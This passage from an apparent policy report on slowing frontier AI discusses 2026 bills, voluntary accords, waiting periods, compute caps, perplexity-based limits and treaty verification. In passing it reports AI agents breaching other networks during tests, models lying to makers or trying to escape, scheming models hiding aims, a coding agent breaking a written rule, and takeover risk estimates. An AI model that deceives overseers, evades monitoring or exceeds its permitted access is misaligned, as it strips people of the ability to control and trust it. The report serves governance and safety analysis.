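An incident that fails just one condition may not lead to new rules. If, for illustration, each incident has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it has only about a 17% chance of meeting them all. A gradual takeoff offers more than one chance, and over ten such incidents the probability that at least one meets every condition is about 84%. But if each incident is half as likely to do so as the one before, because the public has already seen something similar, that probability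 falls to about 30%. A takeoff with more, smaller steps gives more warnings, but each may be easier to ignore.

### What governments did after the summer

The quickest response was the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year.

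The bill would probably not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The OpenAI agents were in a test and used an unreleased model. Anthropic's breaches also happened during structured exercises. A law shouldn't depend on the argument that an agent has left the test once it is inside another company's network. Legislators can still fix the wording, and Lieu has said he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. The bill's history shows why suitable text should be ready before an incident creates a chance to pass a law.

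The main responses at federal level differ a good deal in what they oblige anyone to do.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal effect by early December |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | None: in committee |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Questions for one company, no new rule |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None: a bill |
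| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None: voluntary |
| September 30 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation of AI companies | Uses existing powers |
| November | House members form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | None: an informal group |
| By December 4 | Three broad bills on frontier AI | None: one is still a discussion draft |

An inquiry can still bring out documents that a later law relies on. The FTC's investigation, which an official confirmed to Reuters, reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused it.

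President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and follows up on problems. The accord sets no common testing method, and companies choose their own auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it contains no new regulatory requirements.

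At a meeting on December 3, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their boards' committees "will aim to" review compliance by the end of January too. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and the auditors it chooses have an interest in keeping it as a client.

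The administration may already control releases more tightly than the accord suggests. In its August blueprint for federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote that officials were regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". The review process rests on an executive order of June 2, before the July attack. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the reviews. If ARI is right, the government can stop a dangerous model without waiting for Congress. But developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and voters can't judge whether officials are applying them sensibly.

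Congress did little before the election. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers. By December 4, three serious bills had been proposed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

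| Bill | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended harm that models do to others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A license before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

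The revised FRONTIER Act shows how quickly views of what was acceptable changed. The first version, which grew out of a June draft, would have barred states from adding obligations in several areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the new version overrides only weaker state laws. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

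A new law also has to get past the president, who has dismissed calls for regulation. The Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, who expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI, which would take work away from their committees.

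States and the European Union had AI laws before the July attack. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act date from 2025, and Illinois was already working on its own, SB 315. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them, under a law the EU had adopted two years earlier. The breaches gave regulators a reason to use such powers, which takes much less time than passing a law.

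### How long a law takes to work

After a bill passes, regulators still have to write detailed rules and hire people who can apply them, and companies need time to comply. The table shows how long this takes for two laws and two proposals. The last column converts each delay into doublings of AI capability, assuming one doubling every four months.

| Law or proposal | When it passed | When it takes effect | Delay | Doublings |
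|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | About 12 months | About 3 |
| EU AI Act: bans on some uses | Final vote May 2024 | February 2025 | About 8 months | About 2 |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Same | August 2025 | About 14 months | About 3.5 |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Same | December 2027 and August 2028 | 42 to 50 months | 10.5 to 12.5 |
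| SAFE AI Act, most measures | Not passed | 18 months after passage | 18 months | 4.5 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, detailed rules | Not passed | 90 days after passage | 3 months | Under 1 |

These delays don't include the time before passage. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before the governor signed it, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before the final vote. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July of that year. The figure of 12 doublings shows that a rule written for the systems of 2024 could first apply to very different ones, but it isn't a forecast, since a four-month doubling time may not last that long.

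Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act its biggest problem. At the same pace, models would become about 23 times as capable before most of the law applied. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the regulator would have to write standards that stand up in court and recruit evaluators who can test frontier models. The draft partly addresses this by giving the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. These orders can stop a model that officials already know to be dangerous, but they are less useful for discovering which model that is, since the evaluators would arrive later.

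### The five principles as a bill in waiting

Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is now asking for regulation, had a policy ready before the summer. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei as writing that the world had to work with "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" and that governments should block or reverse the release of unsafe models. That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out requirements for developers, including published test results, regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator.

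Amodei's essay of November 30 goes further. He proposes five principles for any federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release and can also block training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
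3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

A law based on the first two would have applied to the July attack, because both cover models that a company uses internally before release. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want obeying the law to shield a company from lawsuits. thezvi supports both points.

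But the outline is not yet the kind of finished proposal Kingdon had in mind, because it doesn't define a frontier model or an unacceptable risk, or set the size of a penalty. thezvi doubts that the first two principles would have much force. Major developers already test their models before release, and a company that wanted to mislead regulators could fill a risk report with harmless material. According to thezvi, Anthropic itself wrote one document to satisfy California's law and relies on another in practice.

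Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whose essay Common Dreams reports on, make the deeper objection that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a given model will become. They argue that approving models one by one is therefore bound to fail, and that companies would go on as before "with a stamp of approval". They are right that tests can miss dangers, and evaluation awareness makes this worse. But tests can still catch some dangerous models, and the proposal includes general limits on speed that don't depend on judging each model correctly. It is unclear whether those limits are strict enough. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposal would not stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellect, with a pause on advanced development until comprehensive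 regulation exists.

Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with much of the essay but distrusts Anthropic, the company behind it. He says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. He suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports that bill.

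The SAFE AI Act now comes close to that bill. The draft would place government evaluators inside companies, require testing before internal or external use, and let regulators block a release. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Amodei has promised that passing as much of his five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities as chief executive. Supporting this bill, or saying specifically what is wrong with it, would be better evidence of that commitment than another essay.

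### Whether to wait for harm

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a mistake to rely on warning shots. Around 2010, they recall, people argued that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in experiments, and humanity's response was "more or less, a collective shrug". Each case happened in the least worrying way, in an artificial setting and only some of the time. They expect that when a later AI tries a little harder, people will treat it as old news, and that the attempt that works will come too late to serve as a warning.

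Yudkowsky and Soares add that the warning will probably point to the wrong remedy. An AI clumsy enough to be caught is not the kind that could kill everyone, so companies can always blame something other than the race toward more powerful systems. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, developers could answer that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to them, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opening. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that a disaster mostly helps whoever is already prepared. They conclude that governments should halt the development of superintelligence now.

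Yet a great deal of safety law has come from harm. In 1937 a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress passed the law that later let Kelsey stop thalidomide. A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress since 1933. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two years later Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration. Yudkowsky and Soares praise that agency for investigating every crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents are now extremely rare. Rules made after disasters have evidence behind them, and voters accept their burdens because they have seen what happens without them. A law written before the evidence exists faces the other half of the evidence dilemma, and it may be hard to change afterwards.

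Aviation is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. A plane crash kills the people on one aircraft, and engineers can usually find the cause. Waiting for accidents before regulating AI assumes that the worst one will be survivable and that investigators will understand it, but Anthropic could find no single root cause even for the breaches of 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument about the most dangerous outcomes, because a catastrophe could leave nobody able to pass laws.

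Their prediction that people would shrug off such incidents fits 2026 less well. After the breaches, voters told pollsters that AI had influenced their vote, and members of both parties backed a draft law that would let officials slow AI research. The incidents were not the only cause, and no federal law had followed by early December, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the drug amendments took less than three months from the newspaper story. Even so, the new Congress will have far more to work with than the old one had in July.

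Legislators can pass a law before a disaster without imposing its harshest measures, such as a halt to training, on the basis of a forecast. They can tie those measures to a trigger, which could be a test result or a stated kind of breach. The law could start by setting up the regulator and the evaluators and requiring reports of incidents in tests as well as in products. The difficulty is political. Kefauver had a drug bill and years of hearings behind him, and he still needed the thalidomide disaster to get it passed.

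## Waiting periods, compute caps and shared capability limits

A rule with a trigger takes effect only after an accident or a test result. Other proposals would slow AI research on a schedule, regardless of what the latest model has done, so that every new model brings a decision point. A waiting period limits how soon a company may use a new model in its own research. A compute cap limits how much computing power the company may use for that research, and a capability limit restricts how capable a model it may train.

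### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

AI companies use their own models to help build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei, quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes it as a spectrum. For years companies have had models write code for filtering training data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor without any human taking part in or understanding the process. A waiting period draws a line between the two by barring a company, for a fixed time, from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

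At the end of November, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day waiting period. It covers every model that advances the frontier, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, but Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, had suggested nine months in *How to pace the US frontier*.

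During the waiting period, testers can look for faults in a model before it helps make the next one. If they find a serious fault, the company can discard the model without having to work out which code or training data it contributed. The wait also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

Two weeks is short for such testing. The agent described earlier fails seriously about once in a thousand hours, so one copy has about a 29% chance of showing the fault in 14 days, and ten copies have about a 97% chance. Even ten copies would miss a fault that takes a month of work to develop in each copy.

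The company is allowed to sell the model while it waits. With a nine-month wait, the public would probably get most models before their developers could use them for research. Companies now tend to use new models for research first, so outsiders would see new capabilities earlier than they do today.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to examine how staff used the new model and decide what counted as capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. The exemption for safety work is the obvious weak point, because the same work can improve both safety and capability. When OpenAI trained its long-running research model to remember instructions during long tasks, it made the model safer and more useful. A company could also improve its models in many small steps, with no model "significantly" more capable than the last. The AI Futures Project would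 drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

Tech Trenches doubts that a written rule is enough even with honest staff. Its author gives coding agents a file of prohibitions, and one agent twice broke a rule written in capital letters by uploading code it should have kept local. Anthropic could depend less on every employee and agent obeying a written rule if it gave only its safety teams access to a new model for the first 14 days.

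### How much time a wait buys

Lifland and his colleagues used their forecasting model to estimate how far each measure would push back two milestones.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

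The same modeling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

These are all medians of wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would apply only to significantly better models, so it would probably gain less time. The estimates also depend on the group's view that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which other forecasters doubt.

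A simplified example shows how the delay builds up. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and each successor takes the same amount of work to build. That work would take eight months at the speed researchers had before model 1.

| Time to build | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2, with help from model 1 | 4 months | 4.25 months | 5 months |
| Model 3, with help from model 2 | 2 months | 2.25 months | 3 months |
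| Model 4, with help from model 3 | 1 month | 1.25 months | 2 months |
| Total | 7 months | 7.75 months | 10 months |

During each wait, researchers keep using the previous model and work at half the speed the new one would allow, so a wait delays progress by half its length. A 60-day wait therefore adds one month per generation, which lengthens the first step by a quarter but doubles the last. If AI turned out to speed up research only a little, the wait would cause almost no delay. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt rapid self-improvement can therefore accept the rule.

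### Capping the computing power spent on research

A compute cap limits how much computing power a company can use to train models, run experiments and operate the AI agents that help its researchers. In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project set the cap indirectly, through minimum shares for other uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run existing models for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that discoveries from the safety research would improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would. If the customer share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause.

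Auditors would check that the computing power reported as customer use served customers. Even so, a company could get around the limit by having a customer generate training data with its model and send the data back, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on any data retained from customer use. A company that saw a pause coming could still produce a large stock of training data beforehand.

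The safety share is harder to police because an auditor often cannot tell safety research from capability research. The proposal therefore requires companies to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would be doing research that its rivals could copy. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the rules work.

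Better methods can make up for some of the missing computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing power required doubled each year, so a cap would hinder such work more over time. But his analysis is evidence against relying on compute caps alone. A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing power has a further weakness, since a company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles its research allowance.

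The AI Futures Project says the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. A commenter on the project's blog replied that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, that no statute mentions compute allocation, and that making a rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months. If capability doubles every four months, it would double three to six times in that period. The objection is strong for a mandatory cap, which would have to be law well before it was needed, but companies could try a voluntary cap in the meantime.

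### Caps or safety cases

Amodei would rather block individual models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Developers would make a safety case for each step, and regulators or licensed assessors would decide whether it was good enough. Lifland prefers compute caps, and his group has argued in a post that pacing by safety case is wrong for now.

In August the same group had rated a well-run system of safety cases above caps, partly because a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and the models can help with safety research. Safety cases also reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design. If a model tries to make its successor share its goals, the right response is to withdraw it, which a cap on computing power does not require.

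The risk is hard to judge. For illustration, the AI Futures Project assumed that going at full speed from fully automated programming to AI better than top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of AI takeover. Good safety rules might reduce that to 40%. Spread across three leading companies over 18 months, a 40% total is roughly 1% per company per month, since a 1% risk in each of 54 company-months compounds to about 42%. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An assessor would have to tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

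Showing that a model is very safe is harder still. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* considers the risk that a model is scheming, meaning that it hides aims its developers would not accept. A company may be able to show an 80% chance that a model is not scheming but be unable to show this with near-certainty. To go from a 20% risk to 0.25%, it would need evidence about 100 times more likely to appear if the model were safe than if it were scheming. Good behavior in tests is much weaker evidence than that if a scheming model would also behave well.

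Companies would also press assessors to approve their models, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Cheating on a compute cap leaves clearer evidence, since the computing either served customers or did not. Caps are therefore the better choice while assessors are new and the science is weak. Their main fault is that a constant percentage slows progress most at the wrong time. Regulators could partly correct this by lowering the share of compute allowed for research as models improve.

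*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues for adjustable measures of this kind, aimed at the range of capabilities where extra time helps most. Instead of a permanent cap, the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, would name in advance the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe harm. If a company passed a threshold, incentives would shift its computing and staff toward other work, such as new applications of existing AI. This would cost less than a permanent cap if the danger never came, but regulators would again have to recognize when a company had reached the threshold.

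### A limit measured by perplexity

Developers need a common measure to agree on a limit on how good a model may become. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22), Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which developers already track during pretraining.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the real next token a probability *p*, its surprise is −ln *p*. This is zero if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the token a 50% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. The average surprise over a text of *N* tokens is the log-perplexity:

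log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average surprise. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The surprises are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, the average is 0.83, and the perplexity is about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

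OpenAI published its log-perplexity on a sample of its own internal code. The last two columns convert those figures.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
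| Next range in which Pachocki expects major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to become harder to monitor and better at recognizing tests. He is particularly worried that AI may start to improve pretraining itself. OpenAI's models produced a rush of mathematical results once they reached 0.76, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

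He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. Such a limit has a practical advantage over the tests described earlier, because developers can watch perplexity fall during pretraining and stop before they have a finished model.

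The proposal is only an outline so far. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

The most common technical objection concerns tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total surprise of 1,000, but one company's tokenizer cuts the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300. The first model's log-perplexity (its surprise per token) is 1.00, about the level of GPT-3.5, and the second's is 0.77, close to the level of OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits"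 for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would place its models much nearer to any limit.

Companies can correct for this by dividing the total surprise by the size of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer. They can also use the same test and tokenizer, as Microsoft did when it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set. But OpenAI's earlier figures may have the same problem, because it changed tokenizers after GPT-4, and thezvi reports concern that the published series may not correct for the change.

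A more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture capability gains made after pretraining. As thezvi notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have nearly the same perplexity. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training, including the training that produced reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and proposes using perplexity together with other measurements, which would then have to capture much of those later gains.

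Perplexity measures confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 51% always has the right best guess, and its perplexity is 1.96. A model that gives nine correct tokens 99% each and a tenth only 30% has a lower perplexity, 1.14, though its best guess may be wrong once in ten.

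No model can predict text perfectly, so the scale also has a floor, but its value is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable surprise, and an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Equal steps down the scale could therefore represent larger and larger gains in ability, and a limit set slightly too low could let through a much stronger model than intended.

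Finally, companies could cheat. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily make a model do worse on a known test on purpose. Independent evaluators could keep the test text secret from developers, but not if the test uses OpenAI's internal code, which only OpenAI and those it trusts can see.

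Stein-Perlman adds that limiting models would still let an overhang of better methods build up. He prefers compute caps or, failing those, waiting periods. Both also cover research between large training runs, which a perplexity limit does not. Perplexity figures are useful even without a limit because they let outsiders see pretraining speeding up, and thezvi calls on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs.

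On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Society could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They would limit even a well-behaved AI because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

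Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between developers, whereas Amodei wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that their essay gives governments no specific role and does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. It also reports that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure.

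Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also be breaking competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. To agree on a limit safely, the companies would therefore need the government's involvement and perhaps a new exemption from Congress.

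### What an agreement between states needs first

A domestic rule cannot bind foreign developers. To cover them, governments would have to agree on limits and be able to check each other's compliance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Inspectors can track the movement of chips, and manufacturers can modify chips to help enforce the rules.

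The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. It measures the size of training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
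| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The ban would start at less training compute than the models of 2025 used. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model like it, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods get more out of the same amount of compute every year.

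The treaty depends on governments knowing where the chips are. They would find existing ones through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the approval rules begin, but about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

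Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored chips to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. The treaty would also restrict research into better methods, which inspectors would police through interviews and whistleblowers. Compliance with this restriction would be much harder to verify than the location of a chip, and Barnett's findings suggest the restriction would matter a good deal. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. If a country refused to comply, the coalition could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt its project.

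Little of this machinery exists. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Data centers must also answer questions about their customers. The rule should help the US government learn who is using advanced chips, but its threshold is almost 50 times the treaty's, and ChinaTalk doubts that officials will enforce it. It is meant to slow China down and gives neither country a right to inspect the other.

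The United States and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. A hotline could give one government early warning of the other's accident, but it would not let either check a claim that training has stopped.

The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, a sudden agreement might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips, because nobody could verify what the chips were doing. Equipment that let inspectors confirm a data center was only running existing models would make a halt much less disruptive. This equipment takes time to develop, so the policy recommendations published by Noahpinion include funding verification technology and keeping diplomatic options open before anyone has decided on a slowdown. This is good advice even for governments that doubt they will ever want a treaty.

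Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* presents the AI Futures Project's plan, a joint US-Chinese pause of a couple of years, as similarly unlikely, comparing it to a fairy tale.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. It thinks China is four to eight months behind in capability but relies heavily on American work, so China would also slow down if American companies stopped.

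ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, and buy similar training data more cheaply a few months later. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. If those companies held back new releases for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

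Limits on American research would reduce the US lead more than delaying releases would. The article relies on an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so a US company that gave up half its computing power would lose a little over three months. These estimates are uncertain because evidence about distillation is scarce and companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder. If that works, Chinese progress will depend less on American releases, and delaying those releases will slow China less.

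Lifland agrees that a domestic slowdown is useful but doubts that it could make the risks "very small", as Amodei seems to think. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a deal like the one Scher and colleagues have drafted. If China refused, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei opposes a pause and wants talks with China alongside strict controls on chip exports.

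Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to make powerful AI safe. A 60- to 90-day waiting period has a modeled delay of up to five months, slightly less than most estimates of the American lead. The United States could take a few extra months for safety on its own and keep its lead, but only an international agreement could provide five or ten years. Nobody has shown that a few months would be enough, which is a good reason to start work on verification now.

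Even a short domestic slowdown may never begin if officials always want a larger lead first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before slowing down, and nobody gave a clear answer. A government could settle this in advance by naming the lead, in months, at which its companies would slow down and the lead at which they could speed up again.

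## Who can take the decision

Naming a lead in advance settles when a country should slow down, but somebody still has to give the order and get companies to obey it. A company whose model has crossed a threshold has the same problem on a smaller scale. Halting AI development takes four powers, which are often in different hands:

- to see the evidence, such as test results, alarms and records of what a model did;
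- to stop a training run, a model's use inside the company, or a release;
- to veto a restart, so that work stays halted until the holder of the veto is satisfied;
- to make others stop, meaning competing developers.

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability but cannot halt the model can only warn people about it. A cloud provider could cut off a developer's computers within minutes, but it usually doesn't know what the developer is running on them. If nobody can veto a restart, a company can obey an order to stop, then resume a week later with nothing changed.

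The table is current as of early December 2026. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

| Holder | See the evidence | Stop | Veto a restart | Make others stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Yes, in their own company | Yes | Yes | No |
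| Boards and safety committees | What managers report to them | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper | No |
| Staff on duty | Alarms and records in their own area | Yes, one job at a time | No | No |
| Outside evaluators | What their contracts allow | No | No | No |
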